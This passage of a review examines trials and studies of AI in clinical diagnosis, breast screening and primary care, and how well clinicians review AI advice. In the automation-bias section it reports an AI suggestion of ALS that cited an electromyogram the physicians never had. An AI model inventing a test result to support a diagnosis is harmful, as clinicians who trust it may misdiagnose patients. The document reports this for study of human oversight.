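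Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned system for the improvement over the 2023 trial, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. This is plausible, but the two groups of doctors also differed. In the earlier trial, 16% had never used an LLM, compared with about 9% in the later one. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the redesigned system would separate the two effects.

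### Measuring potential harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to measure how dangerous mistakes are, which a scale that rewards good reasoning cannot do. The paper's 2026 version adds a randomized trial. The benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug, referring the patient or giving advice, for a total of 4,249 possible actions.

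Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A high rating means that a good plan includes the action, and a low one means that the plan should not include it. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm. The errors are scored as follows:

| Severity | Omission: plan leaves out an action rated | Commission: plan includes an action rated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
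| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe. The overall score combines the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the plan included, both weighted by severity. An LLM does the grading, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

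In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's plan as the stronger one.

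The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them, and as a group they scored higher overall than the best general-purpose LLMs. Every system had a lower rate than a plan to do nothing, which would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

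Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and they are harder for a reviewer to catch. A doctor can spot a dangerous drug by reading the plan, but can only notice a missing test by working out independently what the plan should contain. A quick approval is therefore likely to miss the most common kind of severe error.

The error rates do not predict how many patients would come to harm. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned advice and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The rates better indicate what could happen if a doctor treated the AI's answer as a complete plan.

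### Physicians with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues then tested 101 fully qualified generalist physicians on the same benchmark. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied between physicians. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill were unlikely to distort the comparison.

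The physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many of the AI systems alone. Some did not use the AI when it was available. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with a higher score. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions, but physicians chose when to use it, so their skill or the difficulty of the case may explain part of the larger gap.

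The researchers also read all 222 conversations and found that GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. They calculated that if the physicians had added all its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same conversations.

The calculation suggests that the physicians knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned, which supports having a doctor involved. It also suggests that they lost more by leaving out its good suggestions than they gained by leaving out its bad ones. However, a hospital could not simply tell doctors to accept every suggestion. The raters considered medical harm but not cost, so a wasteful plan with many extra tests could still score well. Physicians may also have left out routine advice to save typing, not because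 they disagreed with it.

### One AI reviewing another

The reviewer can be a language model instead of a clinician. Wu and colleagues tried three arrangements using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a serial chain, a second model revised the first one's answer. In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and another combined their answers.

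Only some of these combinations improved on the best single model. The result depended most on the strength of the model that gave the final answer. Models also did better when reviewing another model's work than when reviewing their own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, probably because different models make partly different mistakes, as doctors and LLMs do.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, tested a more elaborate arrangement on 300 published cases. An LLM wrote separate opinions in the roles of different specialists, then combined them over several rounds of criticism and revision. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion alone on all five criteria that applied to both. But they also used more computation, and Bokov and colleagues note that repeated attempts by a single model can improve answers without any discussion, so it is unclear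 how much of the gain came from the review.

AI review would be cheap enough to apply to every case, so it is a serious alternative to human review for catching errors. However, these tests measured written plans, and neither study compared AI and human reviewers on the same AI answers.

### Language models working alone

Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, on several sets of cases that doctors had already attempted. Its median score was 86% on the five management cases from the GPT-4 trial, about twice that of doctors with GPT-4. It scored 97% on the six diagnostic vignettes, 20 points higher than unaided doctors, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its written reasoning received a perfect score in 78 of 80 assessments, compared with 28 of 80 for fully qualified doctors. However, it was not significantly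 better than doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that should not be missed.

The researchers used a later version, o1, for the Boston emergency cases. Its lead over the better of the two physicians was widest on arrival, when the least was known about the patient (65.8% against 54.4%), and had narrowed by admission (79.7% against 75.9%). If this pattern holds more widely, an AI opinion may be most useful at the start of care.

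In Microsoft's study of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI had to gather information for itself. MAI-DxO is software that directs an LLM to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how the test works. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and has to ask for any further information. A second LLM, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. The test also counts the cost of each visit and investigation.

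*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, states that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly. Generalist doctors diagnosed 22% correctly without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The report also includes an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases as hard as the journal's. The comparison therefore shows that the AI beat generalists on cases outside their usual practice, but not that it beat the care such patients would normally receive.

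The test conditions made a large difference to the doctors' scores. In the 2025 version, 21 American and British doctors got only 19.9% right, but they could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The 36% figure is a fairer baseline, and the AI's lead over it is still very large.

The AI's setup also mattered. In the 2025 paper, the orchestrator raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. A doctor typing questions into a general chatbot would not get this benefit, so the score for AI alone can overstate the quality of the advice a doctor sees.

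### What vignettes and simulations leave out

Before a vignette is written, someone has already done much of the diagnostic work by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests and deciding which findings to include. Goh and colleagues caution against reading their trial as support for AI diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarized the information that GPT-4 used so well. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs may have an advantage on vignettes that they would not have with a real patient, because the text they learn from often includes cases in this format.

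Microsoft's test restores some of the missing information-gathering, since the AI has to decide what to ask. But information is easier to get from the gatekeeper than from most patients, who may forget when their pain started or hide how much they drink. The test also doesn't account for patients getting worse while they wait for a scan. The Boston emergency records are more realistic because they are unedited, but they contain only what staff noticed and recorded.

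Results also depend on the choice of cases. Medical journals publish cases because they are difficult or unusual, but most patients in general practice have common conditions. An AI that readily suspects rare diseases could do very well on journal cases but send many healthy people for tests in general practice. The NOHARM cases are closer to everyday practice, but they come from outpatients whose doctors were puzzled enough to ask a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to hospital patients or to simple primary care visits.

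None of these studies measured how the AI's advice affected what happened to patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the important decisions in an emergency department are often how urgently to treat someone and whether to admit them, and a more accurate list of diagnoses may not change either decision. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the emergency cases for the o1 study.

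Some of the omissions favour the doctors. In the two diagnostic trials, doctors spent roughly nine to 12 minutes on each case, worked without interruptions and were told to put quality before speed. A doctor approving AI suggestions at the end of a long shift would probably check them less carefully. In real practice, doctors could therefore benefit from access to the patient but have less time to think.

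### Why doctors with AI scored below AI alone

The trials that used GPT-4 gave these scores:

| Task and form of AI help | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, ordinary chatbot | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis, AI as second opinion with synthesis | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Diagnosis, AI as first opinion with synthesis | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |

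In the trial in the first row, the doctors wrote their own answers and could consult GPT-4 as they worked. They were not reviewing its output, so the gap between GPT-4's 92% and the doctors' 76% does not measure harm done by oversight. Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers' prompt produced.

When the redesigned system showed each doctor a full AI analysis, most of the gap disappeared, which supports the view that the doctors in the first trial made little use of the advice. In the NOHARM conversations, the physicians also left out many of the good suggestions on their screens. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than GPT-4, so a better model alone does not solve this problem.

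For a patient, though, it makes no difference whether the doctor rejected a correct suggestion or never asked for it. If a hospital gives its doctors a chatbot and leaves every decision to them, their diagnoses become only modestly more accurate, even when the AI alone would have done much better. The trials support Emanuel and colleagues on this point, but they do not support the further claim that a doctor who edits the AI's finished answer will make it worse, because no trial tested that arrangement.

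They also reveal little about the correction rate. An AI that scores about 90% on six vignettes makes few mistakes for doctors to catch, and the researchers, unlike those in some other trials, did not plant any. The 12 worse decisions in the second-opinion group show that consulting an AI can do harm, but the published counts do not separate doctors who followed bad advice from those who misused good advice.

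To test case-by-case review directly, researchers could give doctors the AI's complete answer, ask them to approve or change it, and have blinded graders score both versions. The difference between the scores would be the effect of the review. Researchers could also count the errors that doctors corrected and the errors they added, which would give the two rates used in the formula for review.

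## Evidence from screening programmes and working clinics

Most large studies with real patients compare clinicians working with AI to ordinary care. Few compare AI alone to AI with clinician review, which is the comparison needed to assess a rule requiring review. The large studies are still useful because several also recorded what happened when a clinician and the software disagreed.

### How the MASAI trial chose between one reader and two

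In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The second reader finds roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 women, but doubles the number of readings. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

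Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

1. A program called Transpara gives each woman's films a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale should put about a tenth of women at each level.
2. Films that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Films that score 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first decided.
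3. The radiologist knows the score from the start, reads the films unaided, and then turns on marks that show suspicious areas. Only films with scores of 8 to 10 have these marks.
4. The 1% of films with the highest scores carry an extra flag. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her, or takes a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

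In practice only 7% of the films scored 10, so more than nine in ten women in this group had one human reader instead of the usual two. No woman got a result from the software alone.

Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to determine which group's films they would read, so they did not choose when to use the AI. This kept enthusiasts from reading all the AI films and sceptics from reading all the others.

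### Cancers, false alarms and interval cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
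|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

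The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a clear result. Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that the extra detections helped patients.

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI would be no more than 20% above the rate with double reading. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported group therefore met this criterion, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

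The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, while radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening. Chance aside, the remaining 65 or so must be tumours that would have come to light later, perhaps at the next screening round, or never. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity, but only finding the first kind benefits the woman. The types of tumour are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and each group had only three cases of the least aggressive grade of non-invasive cancer. If the software is mostly bringing diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the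 other group at the next screening.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists used AI software, and one radiologist instead of two read most films. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two without it. It can't show what the remaining radiologist contributed, because it had no group in which the software read films alone.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. The radiologists certainly prevented many recalls, since they cleared about 400 of the 655 women the software had flagged. Whether they were right to do so depends on how many of those 400 women turned out to have cancer, since in those cases the radiologists had overridden a correct warning rather than a false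 alarm.

### Germany's PRAIM study

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, co-written by staff of the software's maker, Vara, describes two functions of the software. One tagged films as "normal" if the software classified them with high confidence as showing nothing suspicious, and 57% of films received this tag. The other, called the safety net, displayed an alert only if a radiologist had passed a film that the software classified as highly suspicious. The software displayed no assessment for any other film.

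Two radiologists still read every film. Each chose, for each film, whether to use the viewer with AI or their usual one, and a film counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, a rate 17.6% higher (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

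The safety net accounts for many of the extra cancers found. It appeared on 2,233 films, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them. Of the women in those 1,077 cases, 204 had breast cancer that would otherwise have gone undetected in that round.

The study's weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI, and their choice depended on the films. Some worked through the films tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. They did this because the AI viewer could not, for a time, enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus meetings went more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. As a result, the films read without AI contained more cancers to begin with.

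The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to films that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a much smaller gap. The adjusted estimate held up under several checks, including one that replaced the AI with a placebo, where the difference almost vanished. But the adjustment can only account for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists also chose their viewer because of something they noticed in the images, the estimate could be too high or too low. MASAI rules out this problem by assigning participants at random.

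PRAIM also can't show how much reading the AI saves, because radiologists still did all the usual readings, or whether the extra cancers were worth finding, because the published results don't report interval cancers. Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI because more than half of the adjusted increase in detected cancers was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Both studies also covered radiologists' first years with the software, which was probably too early to show any loss of unaided skill like that reported in a colonoscopy study.

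### What radiologists added to the AI's "normal" results

PRAIM's main comparison is between radiologists with and without AI. The films tagged "normal" also allow a rough comparison of AI with and without radiologists, because radiologists still read those films after the software had in effect classified them.

The AI-supported group had 154,891 such films. Radiologists disagreed with the tag and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. The human check therefore found one cancer for every 7,745 women and caused 1,885 unnecessary recalls, or about 94 for each cancer found.

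The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the films tagged "normal". Compared with screening without AI, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, against 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Under the earlier formula, which weights errors by harm, having radiologists check these films does more good than harm only if missing a cancer at one screening is more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would say it is, because a recall usually means some anxious days and another scan, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Others would point out that some of the 20 cancers would have been found in time anyway.

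A careful reader might have found more than the 20 cancers reported among films tagged as normal. Radiologists knew about the tag and spent an average of 39 seconds on these films, compared with 67 seconds on the rest. They found 25 cancers in 107,164 films that the software also classed as normal but that they read outside the AI viewer, a rate of 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 in the AI-supported group. The tag may have made them less watchful, but the gap could have other causes, because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose which films to read in the viewer. Nobody knows how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed, so PRAIM does not provide a correction rate.

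Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared different readers on the same women's films. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed on a par with two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that even when AI read alone, films above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting of radiologists. The software could therefore clear a woman without human help, but it couldn't recall her. PRAIM's calculation assumes the same arrangement, and both studies indicate that it need not reduce the number of cancers found.

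But results from one place may not hold in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. With 39 months of follow-up, the software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, at a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it on new films at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to change the threshold for flagging cancer because the new films differed from the old ones. Someone has to monitor the system for such shifts, but that does not require a radiologist to approve every film.

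### Why averages can mislead

Large effects can cancel out in a trial's average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having professional radiologists read past chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their accuracy, while the clinical history did.

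Radiologists did better with AI when its prediction was confident (close to "certainly present" or "certainly absent") and worse when it was uncertain, a difference that the average concealed. Suppose that confident predictions prevent ten errors in a batch of films and uncertain ones cause ten. The average effect is zero, but a hospital that showed its radiologists only the confident predictions would prevent the first ten errors without causing the other ten. PRAIM's software worked roughly this way, which may partly explain why it did well.

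Agarwal and colleagues attributed the unrealised benefit of AI help to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same image, an error called correlation neglect. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that the best policy was usually to assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

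The effect of AI assistance varies between radiologists as well as between films. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that AI improved the performance of some and worsened that of others. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more, although the pooled clinical studies suggest that junior clinicians do. The AI's errors mattered a great deal, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

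Both experiments gave clinicians AI assistance with past images, so no patient's care depended on the answers. They are still a reason to be cautious about MASAI. Sixteen radiologists at one Swedish unit read all of the trial's films, and a different sixteen might gain more or less from the same software.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Primary care is harder to study than screening, because patients arrive with every kind of complaint and there is often no later test to settle the diagnosis. The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of training and a year of supervised practice.

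Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in the visit, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis or a prescription. The officer then sees a green tick if the model flags no problems, a yellow bell that they can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they must read before continuing. They don't have to follow the advice. Officers had to ask an earlier version for help, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

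Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one diagnostic error avoided every 18 visits. Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out the study, so an outside test was important.

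That test came from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. The trial was cluster-randomized, so each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. An expert panel judged whether treatment had failed.

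Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it. Some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

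Yet experts who read 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred the AI group's notes. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI. Two explanations could reconcile this with the main result. First, most clinic patients with a cough or a fever get better whatever the officer writes, so even a real improvement in diagnosis would prevent few failures within two weeks. Second, the rare cases may matter most. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a child whom a Penda clinician would have sent home without the tool. A specialist then confirmed the child's diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in events as rare as death or admission to hospital.

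Alternatively, AI may improve notes more than it improves care. Someone who reads the record later sees only what the officer wrote down, and an LLM is very good at spotting what is missing from a note.

### Notes compared with patients

An experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, could distinguish between these explanations because a physician also saw every patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers to examine a patient and draft a care plan, then revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one had used the LLM's feedback.

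After feedback from the LLM, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. They said that the LLM had improved care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw hardly any difference. About 43% of the original plans missed a diagnosis that needed treatment, and the feedback did not change that figure. The share of plans that left out a necessary drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

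The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not find significantly more people with any of the three conditions.

Academic doctors who had only the written records of 59 of these patients judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians on site may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep to a more aggressive treatment. Either way, the gap is a reason to give less weight to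 the reviews of notes from Nairobi, though not to dismiss them.

### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

Diagnostic software can't help if clinicians don't use it. In the British TRICORDER trial, 96 general practices received stethoscopes that record 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a weak heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease. Another 109 practices carried on as usual.

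Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* that, after a year, practices with an AI-enabled stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than practices without one. Their rate of new diagnoses was 6% lower, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. This analysis counted all patients registered at practices with the stethoscope, including those never examined with it.

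Few patients were examined with the AI stethoscope. The 972 clinicians who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each over the year, in practices with more than 700,000 patients in total. Even an excellent device could hardly change the overall result if it reached fewer than two patients in a hundred. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to GPs not using the device consistently. Moth writes in the blog post *An AI Stethoscope Found 3.5 Times More Heart Disease* that 70% of doctors stopped using it, a figure that does not appear in the trial's abstract.

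Kelshiker and colleagues did find higher detection rates for all three conditions among patients whom clinicians examined with the heart-scanning stethoscope. This is much weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because GPs are more likely to use the device on patients who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and those patients are more likely to have heart disease. TRICORDER is a fair test of giving busy clinicians an optional AI tool, but it provides little evidence about the tool's accuracy and none about whether a GP should check its results.

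### Whether clinicians can filter the AI's advice

The Kenyan and Nigerian trials also added AI to clinicians' work, but both examined which advice the clinicians took. This is the closest either trial came to testing the value of a human check.

In Kano, the LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. For tests and prescriptions, following a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's own decision as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that having a person in the loop did not filter out the LLM's poorer suggestions.

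In Nairobi the advice was much better, so the officers' task was mainly to accept it. Agweyu and colleagues had experts assess 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

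Health workers in one trial could barely tell good advice from bad, and officers in the other often failed to act fully on advice that was nearly always sound. Both results count against the assumption that a reviewer will correct the AI's errors and keep its correct answers. However, these clinicians had about three years of training, and specialists may judge advice better. Red alerts are also an unusual sample, because they appear only when the software classifies the officer's decision as a serious mistake.

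The patients in Kano would not have done well with the LLM alone either. Its advice on tests and drugs was no more likely to be good than bad, and it had only the information that the health worker had noticed and typed in. Its feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded for the same patients, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

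## Why clinicians miss AI errors

The health workers in Kano and the clinical officers in Nairobi could see the AI's advice but often used it poorly. Clinicians accept wrong answers from software for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. The usual explanation is automation bias, a failure to scrutinise the suggestion properly. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

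### Reasons for accepting a wrong answer

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a written case from a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In support, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but the physicians had never received one for this patient.

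A physician who then answers "ALS" could have done so for any of these reasons:

| Explanation | Why the physician answers "ALS" | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the answer because it comes from software, without checking it against the notes | The same wrong answer from software and from a colleague |
| Anchoring | Sticks to the first diagnosis they come across, whatever its source | The same wrong answer before and after the physician makes a diagnosis |
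| False information | Believes that the electromyogram exists | The wrong diagnosis with and without the invented test result |
| Reasonable trust | Knows that the software is usually right and has no good way to tell when it isn't | The same wrong answer from software with a high and a low known error rate |

Reasonable trust is the hardest of these to tell apart from automation bias. In a hypothetical example, a doctor is right in 75% of cases, an AI is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 cases, only the AI would be right in 225 and only the doctor would be right in 75. If the doctor can't tell these two kinds of case apart, the doctor will be right most often by always siding with the AI. A researcher who looked only at the 75 cases would see the doctor give up a correct diagnosis every time, even though the doctor was following the most accurate policy available.

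Missing an AI error becomes automation bias if a reasonable check would have exposed the error. In the ALS case, a physician could have looked for the electromyogram in the notes and found it missing.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026) planted the ALS suggestion and other errors for their study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

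Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical sources. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

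| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice made the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases. They therefore resisted or never saw many of the errors, but still did much worse than the other group, which got 90% right. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice probably had a larger effect on those who read it than the averages show.

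In this trial, 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI answers, was not enough to make physicians reliable at catching errors of this kind. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant received it.

### The reply to Qazi and colleagues

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of inaccurate information, not automation bias. Both groups had advice from the same AI, and only the accuracy of the advice differed. Physicians would probably also do worse if a colleague, a textbook or a laboratory gave them wrong information, and nobody would call that automation bias.

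To settle the question, the trial would need a group of physicians who received the same flawed text but believed it came from a person, such as a senior colleague. If they scored as badly as those who knew it came from ChatGPT, the wrong content would explain the result. If they scored better, physicians must have been less critical of the advice because it came from an AI. Another group, given accurate advice supposedly from the colleague, would show whether physicians also accept good advice more readily from software.

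Researchers would need a group with no advice to test the separate question of whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. The physicians with flawed advice still had good advice on three cases, so they may have done better overall than they would have without ChatGPT.

Some other experiments did include an unaided group. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe a randomized trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients. The students had either no AI help, accurate explanations from an LLM, or plausible but wrong explanations. Accurate explanations did not improve students' answers, and students given misleading ones were significantly less accurate than those with no help. The misled students also tended to be confident whether they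 were right or wrong, so their own doubt was a poor guide to when they should check.

In an experiment from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 169 people classified images of tissue samples. On the ten samples used to test the effect of a biased AI, people who had the AI's help made an average of 2.21 errors, and those who didn't made 0.69. Both experiments show that bad AI advice can be worse than no advice. Neither compared the AI's bad advice with the same advice from a person, so they don't resolve the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

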